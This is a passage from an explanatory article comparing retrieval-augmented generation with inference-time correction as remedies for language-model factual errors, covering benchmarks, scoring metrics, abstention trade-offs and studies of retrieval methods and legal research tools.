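# Retrieval augmentation versus inference-time correction as remedies for factual errors in question answering and summarisation

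## Factual errors and the points at which they can be corrected

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. They get names and dates wrong when answering questions, and add things that the source does not contain when summarising documents. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements. Further training can reduce them. Other remedies leave the trained model unchanged and act when it is used. Retrieval augmentation fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Inference-time correction acts later, either by altering the choice of words as the model generates text or by checking the finished draft and rewriting what fails. Researchers report gains from both, but disagree about whether the typical error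 occurs because the model lacks a fact or because it does not use one it has available.

### How a model arrives at a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position.

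Suppose the text so far ends with "Ana Ruiz was born in", and only three continuations matter: Madrid with a logit of 5, Cadiz with 4 and Seville with 2. (Real models may split a city's name into several tokens, but the principle is the same.) The softmax gives Madrid 70.5%, Cadiz 26% and Seville 3.5%. No step in this loop checks the sentence against the facts, so if the right answer is Cadiz, a program that always takes the top token will be wrong every time, even though Cadiz's logit is only 1 lower than Madrid's.

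The logits depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from those weights alone. Researchers measure it by asking questions closed-book, without any retrieved text in the prompt. This knowledge is uneven, partly for statistical reasons. During its first and longest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text whose sentences are not labelled true or false. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on errors for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even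 if the training text contains no errors.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had models write short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. For ChatGPT, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the people became less well known. Facts late in a biography were also less often supported than early ones. The paper attributes this partly to error propagation, in which a wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything after it.

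### True to the world, or true to the document

Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with the document the model was given, whether or not that document is right. An answer can easily have one without the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. An answer that copies the name from the passage is faithful but false, while one that gives the current holder from parametric knowledge is true but unfaithful, since nothing in the passage supports it. If the question is instead who held the office according to the document, the old name is correct.

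True but unsupported additions are a particular problem in summaries. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which is not in the reference text. They class this as an extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither confirms nor contradicts, whereas an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. They note that extrinsic additions are often accurate. A reader who wants to learn about Jane Austen may welcome the date, but an editor who needs a summary of one particular document has to treat it as an error.

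A remedy that makes a model follow its documents more closely improves faithfulness directly, but it improves factuality only to the extent that the documents are correct.

### One question and four places to intervene

In an invented example, a model is asked, "In which city was the director of the film *Northern Quay* born?" One document in the collection correctly names Ana Ruiz as the director, and another gives her birthplace as Cadiz. The model's parametric knowledge gives Madrid. Adding the second document to the prompt therefore creates a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two passages.

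"In which city was Ana Ruiz born?" would be a single-hop question, because one passage can answer it. The question about the film is multi-hop because answering it requires linking facts from two passages. Ruiz is the bridge entity, the link that the question does not name. The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of a question asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The bridge entity there is Thom Yorke.

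The first chance to prevent the wrong answer comes before generation. Naive RAG, the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation, searches once with the user's question, puts the top passages in the prompt and lets the model answer. The words "Northern Quay" will probably bring up the page about the film, but the page about Ruiz is less certain to appear because her name is not in the query.

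A system can also search during generation. Suppose the model writes that the director is Ana Ruiz and then reaches her birthplace, where even its most likely token has a low probability. That low probability triggers a new search for the birthplace. Retrieval aimed at a doubtful part of the answer is called targeted retrieval, as is retrieval that returns short spans instead of whole passages. The second query can include Ruiz's name, which the first could not, but it will repeat any mistake in that name. Huang points out that a wrong bridge entity can lead the remaining searches to a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

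Decoding-time correction changes the logits or the model's internal activations at each token, without changing the weights. In the example above, adding 1.5 to the logit of Cadiz would raise its probability from 26% to about 61%, putting it ahead of Madrid. The method adds no new documents, so it can only amplify a signal in favour of Cadiz that is already present in a passage in the prompt or in the model's own computation.

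The last point at which an error can be corrected is after the draft is written. Draft revision splits the finished answer into claims, here "Ana Ruiz directed *Northern Quay*" and "Ana Ruiz was born in Madrid", checks each one, keeps the first and rewrites the second. The result depends heavily on what the checker consults, because the same model, queried without any document, may answer Madrid again.

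Inference-time correction covers the last two remedies, decoding-time correction and draft revision. The categories overlap somewhat, since a reviser that searches for evidence is also a retrieval system. Huang, who reviewed 116 works, sorts methods by what they edit and puts the decision whether to answer at all in a separate category. That decision makes the remedies much harder to compare.

### The question sets

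Most of the evidence comes from a few public question sets. Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine, each with a Wikipedia page, a long answer (usually a paragraph) and a short one. TriviaQA pairs existing trivia questions and answers with documents found by a search engine. Each SQuAD question was written about a single Wikipedia paragraph, and Yang and colleagues observe that most can be answered by matching the question to one sentence. All three sets count as single-hop.

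Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* because Natural Questions and TriviaQA had become too easy. The set has 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer, and the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. They leave open whether skill at short answers carries over to long ones.

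Three datasets are standard for multi-hop questions. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, most of them written by crowd workers to require information from two linked Wikipedia paragraphs. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, which fills question templates with facts from the database Wikidata. One of its examples asks for the founder of the company that distributed the film *La La Land*, which has the same structure as the *Northern Quay* question. MuSiQue chains single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops.

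In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) objected that many questions in the older sets have shortcuts. If only one passage in the prompt mentions anybody's birthplace, a model can copy "Cadiz" from it without working out who directed the film. They therefore removed pairs of questions where a strong model could still answer the second when the answer to the first was masked. Closed-book scores show the effect on difficulty. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 questions from each set. It answered 63.6% correctly on TriviaQA, 28.6% on HotpotQA and 10.6% on MuSiQue.

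TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, so they test whether a model repeats falsehoods that appear often in its training text, whereas the other sets mostly test facts that the training text rarely mentions. Graders judge open answers separately on truth and informativeness, and a model can raise its truth score by saying less.

### What each measure misses

Exact match gives a point only if the answer is identical to the reference. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words: it is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. A third measure asks only whether the answer contains the reference string. With "Cadiz" as the reference, and a scoring script that ignores punctuation but not accents, five possible answers come out like this:

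| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadiz | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Cadiz, Spain | 0 | 0.67 | yes |
| Cádiz | 0 | 0 | no |
| Madrid, not Cadiz | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | no |

If the reference answer is "Cadiz", the false answer "Madrid, not Cadiz" scores higher than the true answer "Cádiz" on two of the three measures. Exact match rejects valid answers that are missing from the reference list, so *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against treating a failed match as proof of a hallucination. Token F1 counts shared words without accounting for the "not" between them. The containment test, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues prefer because it tolerates variation in wording, would also accept an answer that listed every city in Spain. SimpleQA avoids some of these problems by having a second language model compare the answer with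 the reference. That model is instructed to mark any contradiction as incorrect, even if the answer hedges. No comparison with a reference answer can show whether a passage in the prompt supported the answer or whether the model took a shortcut to it.

Long answers need another approach. FActScore splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and reports the percentage that a chosen source supports. Sentences are too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the chosen source, so it measures support by Wikipedia rather than truth. They also note that every fact counts equally, whether it is a birthplace or a cause of death, and that the average excludes responses in which the model declines to answer.

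The measure also covers precision but not recall. A biography with ten facts, six of them supported, scores 60%. A shorter version with only three of the supported facts scores 100%, though it contains half as much true information.

### Fewer errors or fewer answers

The same thing happens with short answers. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. The system's error rate can mean wrong answers as a share of the questions it answered or as a share of all questions asked. The second rate equals the first multiplied by coverage.

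Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. One method makes it decline the 50 questions on which it is least confident, 45 of which it would have got wrong. Another method lets it answer every question and corrects 20 of the wrong answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Error among answered | Error among asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
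| Declines when unsure | 35 | 15 | 50 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Repairs answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The cautious system has by far the lowest error rates in the table, but it corrected no answers and lost five right ones. It lowers its error rates by withholding answers rather than supplying correct ones, such as that Ruiz comes from Cadiz. It may still be the better system for some uses, since a doctor would often rather have no answer than a wrong one.

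Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers, depending on how often they decline to answer. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. The newer model declined 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about people, places and other entities, reports identical knowledge scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each gave matching descriptions for 38.8% of the entities, but their hallucination rates were 30% and 58.67% respectively, because Llama abstained more.

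Scoring rules push models towards one behaviour or the other. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. The obvious fix is to subtract points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of specialist knowledge, subtracts one point for each. Under that rule, the cautious system and the repairing system above tie at plus 20. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested.

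Their separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. It is 23% for the cautious system in the table and 100% for the original model. Repairing 20 of the original model's answers leaves the rate at 100%, because the repaired system still guesses whenever it does not know the answer. A remedy can therefore correct a third of a model's errors without changing this rate. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

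## The case for retrieving documents before answering

Advocates of retrieval point out that many of the questions models get wrong concern obscure people, recent events or facts that have changed since training ended. They argue that most factual errors come from gaps in parametric knowledge, and that neither adjusting the logits nor asking the same model to check its draft can supply the missing fact. It has to come from outside the model, and the simplest time to fetch it is before the model starts writing.

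The gaps persist in current models. Even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience fails about a third of the questions, although failing a question does not prove that the model lacked the fact. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a narrower case for retrieval in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They recommend it for what they call knowledge-based hallucinations and treat invalid inferences as a separate problem that calls for better reasoning. They also say retrieval has other benefits, such as letting readers trace an answer to its source.

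### From a document collection to a prompt

Naive RAG first splits each document into chunks, because whole articles would fill the prompt with irrelevant text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name. Where the cuts fall can matter a great deal. For example, if the article on Ana Ruiz gave her birthplace in its first sentence and listed *Northern Quay* among her films 600 words later, no chunk would contain both facts.

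The program then builds an index, so that it can find chunks quickly. For keyword search, the index records which chunks contain each word. The standard scoring method, BM25, gives a chunk points for every query word it contains, and more points for rarer words. In a common version, a word that occurs in n of N chunks has the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

If only 20 chunks out of 21 million contain "Quay" and 2 million contain "born", BM25 gives the words weights of about 13.8 and 2.4. Each repetition of a word adds less to a chunk's score, and longer chunks need more matches to reach the same score. BM25 requires no training, but it cannot match "a native of Cadiz" to a question about where somebody was born.

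Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a second network to do the same for the question. Training pushes the vectors of questions towards those of passages that answer them. The program multiplies the question's vector by each chunk's vector, number by number, adds up the results, and ranks the chunks with the highest totals first. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding retriever with BM25, a keyword search method, the score of their better system on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8% exact match. The embedding retriever had an advantage there because its earlier training had included Natural Questions. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, BM25 did slightly better, perhaps because the claims contain many names.

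The k highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt. A larger k makes it more likely that the right chunk is included, but also adds more irrelevant text.

For the question "In which city was the director of the film *Northern Quay* born?", BM25 will probably rank a chunk about the film first, followed by the list of Ruiz's films and perhaps something about a harbour. The chunk with her birthplace lacks both words of the title, and although it contains "born" and maybe "director", so do many other chunks. Embedding search has a similar problem, because the opening of any film director's biography resembles the question. With k set to 3, the prompt may well include Ruiz's name but not her birthplace, and the model will fill in Madrid from memory.

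### The original formula

In the 2020 version, the model did not read the passages together. It read the question x with one passage z at a time and computed the probability of an answer y for each. The system then added up the results, weighting each passage by the probability that the retriever gave it:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages z.

The weight p(z | x) comes from a softmax over the retriever's scores, and p(y | x, z) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose that the retriever does find Ruiz's biography, and that the numbers are as follows:

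| Passage | Weight | Probability of "Cadiz" | Probability of "Madrid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page about the film | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Biography of Ruiz | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Page about a harbour | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.34 | 0.435 |

The system answers "Madrid" even though it retrieved the right passage. Two of the three readings, which together carry 70% of the weight, give the model no birthplace, so it answers from memory.

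Lewis and colleagues called this version RAG-Sequence. Their other version, RAG-Token, computes the weighted sum separately for each token, so different passages can supply different parts of an answer. When asked to write a quiz clue for "Hemingway", it drew on one passage for *A Farewell to Arms* and another for *The Sun Also Rises*. The two versions are identical when the answer is one token long.

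Current practice differs from this design in two ways. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together, whereas naive RAG today usually uses an existing retriever and language model without changing either. It also puts all k passages into a single prompt, so the model can connect the film page with the biography, which the original formula did not allow. However, the retriever's scores no longer weight the answer. They determine only which passages enter the prompt and sometimes their order, and the model has to work out which passage to rely on.

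### Rare facts and changing facts

The early results were striking for the size of the models involved. Lewis and colleagues' answering model had 400 million weights, or parameters. With retrieval, it scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, against 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion. They also tested whether they could update the system by replacing its documents. For 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, they asked who held the post:

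| Wikipedia version in the index | Correct on 2016 holders | Correct on 2018 holders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model's weights were the same in both rows, so the documents account for the whole difference. A decoding method probably could not produce the same difference, since a model trained before an election has no data on who won it.

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, looked at rare facts. Their PopQA dataset has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and they used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got only 19%. The extra knowledge in larger models was mostly about popular subjects. On questions about the least popular subjects, a model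 with 2.7 billion parameters and a retriever beat GPT-3 without one.

Adding the single best Wikipedia paragraph raised GPT-3's accuracy across all of PopQA by 7 points. Retrieval corrected the answers to 17% of the questions but introduced errors in another 10%, which GPT-3 had answered correctly without it. The paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second. A bad passage could therefore cause GPT-3 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and this happened mostly with well-known subjects. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed skipping retrieval for popular subjects, which improved accuracy and cut costs.

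In one comparison, GPT-3 also improved considerably when it first wrote its own background passage and then answered from that. The passage added no outside information, so some of the answers GPT-3 had missed must already have been in its weights. This complicates the view that errors come from missing knowledge. However, the method helped little with rare subjects, where the case for retrieval is strongest.

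*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that retrieval helps with changing facts. It tested a method called FreshPrompt on 500 questions, some of which had answers that change within a year. FreshPrompt sends the user's question to Google word for word, sorts the results from oldest to newest and puts them into a prompt with a few worked examples. Under strict grading, which rejects an answer containing any false or outdated claim, FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 28.6% to 75.6%. Accuracy rose from 12% to 59.2% on facts that change within a year, and from 64.3% to 94.4% on facts that almost never change.

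Strict grading somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because plain GPT-4 lost points for warning that its information might be out of date. When graders looked only at the main answer, the gain fell from 47 points to 31.4, which is still very large. Some of that gain comes from answering more questions, since GPT-4 without search had refused to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts.

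### Whether one good search is enough

FreshPrompt needs one search and one call to the model, and its success supports a broader argument against elaborate retrieval. Vu and colleagues compared it with Self-Ask, in which the model breaks a question into sub-questions and searches for each. With GPT-4, Self-Ask scored 47.8% and FreshPrompt scored 75.6%. A defender of simple retrieval could argue that a web search engine already handles the difficult parts, such as matching synonyms and favouring reputable and recent pages. Facts are also repeated across the web, so some page may well state in one sentence that the director of *Northern Quay* comes from Cadiz, which turns a multi-hop question into a single-hop one. On this view, effort should go into improving the search results and adding more of them to the prompt. Raising the number of results from 1 to 15 took GPT-4 from 61.4% to 77.6%.

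The argument is weaker for multi-hop questions, where search helped GPT-4 less than it did on one-hop questions in the same experiment. Without search, GPT-4 scored 27.2% on one-hop questions and 25.9% on multi-hop questions. With FreshPrompt, which searches once, it scored 81.3% and 66.7%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Self-Ask slightly beat FreshPrompt on multi-hop questions, 48.1% to 47.2%, despite being far behind on the rest. Vu and colleagues suggest that splitting questions and searching several times could improve FreshPrompt.

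More recent work still finds simple retrieval hard to beat. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes a minimal pipeline over a varied document collection small enough to run on a single machine. The pipeline improved results on every dataset tested, for models from 8 to 70 billion parameters. It also matched the researchers' own web search and matched or beat Search-o1, a system in which the model decides when to search as it reasons. The comparison with Search-o1 is imperfect, because the researchers' setup matched or beat Search-o1's even with retrieval switched off. The tests include difficult science and mathematics questions, so higher scores may reflect better reasoning as well as fewer factual errors.

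*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without web search on 650 questions, using a second model to judge the answers. The version with search had a win rate of 83.7% on questions about who held a post between two dates, and 78% on questions about precise statistics. These results are weaker evidence for naive RAG than they appear, because the system also tries memory first, filters the search results and checks each claim in its answer, so we cannot tell how much the search itself contributed. An 8-billion-parameter model also has more gaps in its knowledge for search to fill than a leading commercial one.

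Haque and colleagues found a persistent weakness on questions that rest on a false assumption. The system tended to answer these questions instead of rejecting them. They suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching. Vu and colleagues had similarly told the model to check the premise. With GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy on false-premise questions by 23.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by 20.8, because the model did much worse on ordinary questions. GPT-4 lost only 0.6 points overall.

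### Errors that remain after retrieval

Retrieval can fail because the search misses the passage that contains the answer or returns an irrelevant or outdated passage. The model can also ignore or misread a good passage. These failures can produce the same wrong answer, so Huang suggests telling them apart by experiment. One can give the model a verified passage, replace it with a plausible false one, or move it elsewhere in the prompt. If the model answers correctly when given the verified passage, the error came from the search.

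Legal research has provided an unusually detailed look at these failures in commercial products. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three retrieval-based tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Incomplete answers were refusals and correct statements without a citation. Where they could, they also compared the retrieved documents with the answer to work out what had gone wrong. Several causes could contribute to one hallucination:

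| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Share of hallucinations involving:* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable legal source | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Closed-book GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The fairest comparison is with Westlaw's tool, which also appears to have run on GPT-4. Its rate was only 10 percentage points lower, at 33%. Even that difference overstates the benefit of retrieval, because Westlaw's tool answered fewer questions. When it or Ask Practical Law AI gave a direct answer, the answer was not significantly more trustworthy than one from GPT-4.

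These rates are not a guide to what a lawyer should expect today. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the products they tested appear to be older versions. The causes of the errors are more likely to remain relevant.

Some failures were search errors. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. In another example, from the study's preprint (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), Lexis+ AI was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It offered a real case that another judge had decided, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the text used the word "judge" nine times.

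A legal search can also easily retrieve a relevant passage that is no longer valid. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from one California case as current law and cited the case that had overturned it as support. The two cases discuss the same rule in much the same words, so a search based on text similarity has little basis for distinguishing them.

In other cases the search worked and the model misread the result. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. Reasoning errors of this kind contributed to 61% of the tool's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%, so better search alone would probably not have prevented most of them.

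## The case for retrieving short evidence for the claims in doubt

Supporters of targeted retrieval object that naive RAG retrieves whole passages and searches only with the user's original question. A 100-word passage may contain one useful fact and a lot of irrelevant text, and a bad passage can make a model answer wrongly when it would have been right without it, as happened with GPT-3 on PopQA. The original question is also often the wrong query, as in the *Northern Quay* example. They argue that a system should search when a particular claim is in doubt and give the model a few short pieces of evidence.

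That position combines two ideas, shorter evidence and better-aimed searches, and a system can adopt either without the other. Shorter evidence mostly helps when the search can already find the right page, while a new query helps when it can't.

### Searching for single facts

Embedding search compresses a passage into one vector. If a passage covers Ana Ruiz's birth, schooling and first films, its vector blends all three and matches a question about her birthplace less closely than a vector for the birthplace alone would. In *Dense X Retrieval*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether smaller units avoid this problem. They split Wikipedia into propositions, each of which states one fact, cannot be divided further and makes sense on its own. Ordinary sentences often depend on the text around them. For example, "She was born there" would have to become "Ana Ruiz was born in Cadiz"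 to count as a proposition.

GPT-4 split 42,000 passages in this way, and the researchers trained a smaller model on the results, which then split the rest of Wikipedia. When they checked the smaller model's output for 50 passages, 1.3% of the propositions lacked support in the original text and 3.1% could not be understood on their own. The index grew from 41 million passages to 257 million propositions, which average 11 words each.

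To compare the units fairly, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B only the first 500 tokens that each search returned. Averaged over five question sets, propositions beat passages by 2.7 to 4.1 points of exact match, depending on the retriever. Retrieving plain sentences gave more than half of that gain. With the best retriever, 100 tokens of propositions did about as well as 500 tokens of passages (38.4% against 38.5%).

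The advantage was largest for subjects that Wikipedia rarely mentions, which is also where models most need retrieval. Propositions raised the share of questions with an answer among the top five results by roughly 10 to 12 points for retrievers that had not been trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages, but by less than 3 points for those that had. The advantage peaked at 100 to 200 words of retrieved text and shrank as the prompt grew. A current model that can take a very long prompt therefore has less accuracy to gain from propositions, although they would still reduce computation.

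Smaller units may even make multi-hop questions harder. If Ana Ruiz directed *Northern Quay*, the proposition "Ana Ruiz was born in Cadiz" has less in common with a question about the film's director than her full biography does, because the biography might mention the film.

### Trimming passages after the search

A system can also search for ordinary passages and discard most of their text before the model reads them. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a filter called FILCO to do this. The difficulty is deciding which sentences the filter should learn to keep. They tried three tests for picking sentences from training examples, where the correct answer is known:

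- whether the sentence contains the answer;
- how many words it shares with the answer or, when the task is to check a claim, with the claim itself;
- how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is p(answer | sentence, question) divided by p(answer | question).

The filter then learns to make the same selection from the question and the passages alone.

One example shows why the choice of test matters. A model has to judge the claim that people began to domesticate the horse around 2000 BC, and the correct output is "REFUTES". No sentence in the passage contains that word, so the first test leaves the model with no evidence. The second picks a sentence about chariot burials from about 2000 BCE, which seems to support the false claim. The third picks the sentence that dates domestication to about 3500 BCE. On FEVER, the set of claims this example comes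 from, Flan-T5 reached accuracies of 80.9%, 86.4% and 95.8% with filters trained using the first, second and third tests. On Natural Questions, where the answer is usually a phrase in the passage, the first test worked best.

Filtering the top passage shortened the input by 44% to 64%. It raised exact match on Natural Questions by 4.3 points for Flan-T5 and 8.6 for Llama 2, but raised F1 on HotpotQA by only about 1 point. The HotpotQA gains may be small partly because each training example kept a single sentence, while a multi-hop question needs at least two facts. Wang and colleagues also trained the answering models on filtered text, so their results do not show how much a filter would help an off-the-shelf model.

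Xu, Shi and Choi (2023), in *RECOMP*, did leave the answering model unchanged. They compressed five retrieved passages in two ways. One compressor picks the one or two sentences most likely to help. The other writes a short summary, or returns nothing if the passages seem useless. The table gives the exact-match scores of a model with 20 billion parameters:

| Evidence in the prompt | Tokens of evidence | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
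|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% | 49.3% | 17.8% |
| Five full passages | 660–684 | 39.4% | 62.4% | 32.8% |
| Extracted sentences | 37–75 | 36.6% | 59.0% | 30.4% |
| Written summary | 32–64 | 37.0% | 58.7% | 28.2% |
| Best extract, chosen with hindsight | 32–70 | 60.2% | 79.3% | 41.8% |

Both compressors shortened the evidence by about 90% or more, which reduced the computation needed but lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

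The much better results in the last row overstate what a perfect filter could achieve. For each question, the researchers tried the available sentences and kept whichever led to the best result. On Natural Questions, the chosen sentence contained the correct answer only 34% of the time, yet the model answered 60% of the questions correctly. So for at least 26% of the questions, it gave the right answer even though the evidence didn't contain it. Sometimes it presumably knew the answer already, and sometimes one of the many attempts may have been right by luck.

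Trimming evidence can remove the sentence that contains the answer. The five full passages contained the answer to 57% of the Natural Questions, while the extracted sentence contained it for only 28%. Yet accuracy fell by less than 3 points, probably because short evidence also misleads the model less often. When the evidence lacked the correct answer, the model gave a wrong answer found in the evidence 81% of the time with the full passages, but only 33% of the time with the extracted sentence.

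Written summaries can add errors. Xu and colleagues manually checked 30 summaries for each question set and judged a third of the HotpotQA summaries unfaithful to the passages. Extracted sentences largely avoid this risk, though a sentence can still mislead out of context.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

For long answers, the system can select its evidence first and build the text around it. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model mark useful spans in the source documents and sort them into groups, one per sentence of the answer. The model then wrote each sentence from its group of spans and the sentences already written. The spans also serve as citations, so a reader can check a sentence against a few phrases instead of a whole document.

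They compared this with asking the same model, Gemini, to add citations as it wrote. A separate model judged whether the cited text supported each sentence:

| | Sentences supported | Tokens cited per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, citing while writing | 49.8% | 2,153 |
| Long answers, selecting first | 78.7% | 65 |
| Summaries, citing while writing | 88.7% | 844 |
| Summaries, selecting first | 79.5% | 93 |

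Support rose sharply for long answers but fell for summaries. The fall may be partly due to a stricter test, because a whole document is more likely than a few phrases to contain support for a sentence. Human checkers took less than half as long with the shorter citations. However, if the model overlooks a fact in the first step, that fact is unlikely to reach the answer.

Models also misquote, so Slobodkin and colleagues discarded every selected span that they could not find word for word in the documents. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) made misquoting impossible once the model starts a quotation. They had aircraft maintenance in mind, where even a good paraphrase of an approved procedure may break the rules.

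In their method the model opens a square bracket when it wants to quote. From then on, the program compares the quoted words with the supplied documents and sets the logit of every token that would break the match to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. The model can only continue the passage or close the bracket. If the documents contain the words "born in Cadiz" and no other sentence with "born in", then a quotation that starts "born in" has to continue with "Cadiz" or stop. (Since the method changes logits, it is also a form of decoding-time correction.)

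Across the models and datasets, between 98% and 100% of the quotations matched the source exactly, compared with as few as 37% when the same models quoted freely. The method guarantees that a quotation is worded correctly, but not that the model chooses the right text to quote. If another supplied passage says that some other director was "born in Madrid", the model can quote that instead. With the small model Qwen3 4B, the share of exact quotations rose from 87% to 100%, but the share that matched the reference answer stayed at about 33%. The method was also slower on long documents, taking more than 6 seconds per answer compared with about 2 for free quoting. Most of the tests supplied the right document from the start, so they don't show what happens when the search misses it.

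### When the question is the wrong query

One search is enough when the question names both the subject and the fact needed, as Huang points out. The *Northern Quay* question does not name both, and real questions have the same problem. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, ask in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The Wikipedia page about the ride does not give the country, so a system first has to learn that Mack Rides built it and then look up that company.

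Some invented numbers show how much the second query can matter. Suppose that the original question finds the passage about *Northern Quay* with probability 0.8, but finds the passage about its director with probability only 0.3. Once a query includes the name Ana Ruiz, the probability of finding her passage rises to 0.8. If the outcomes are independent, the chances of finding both passages are:

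- one search with the original question: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24%;
- two linked searches: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64%.

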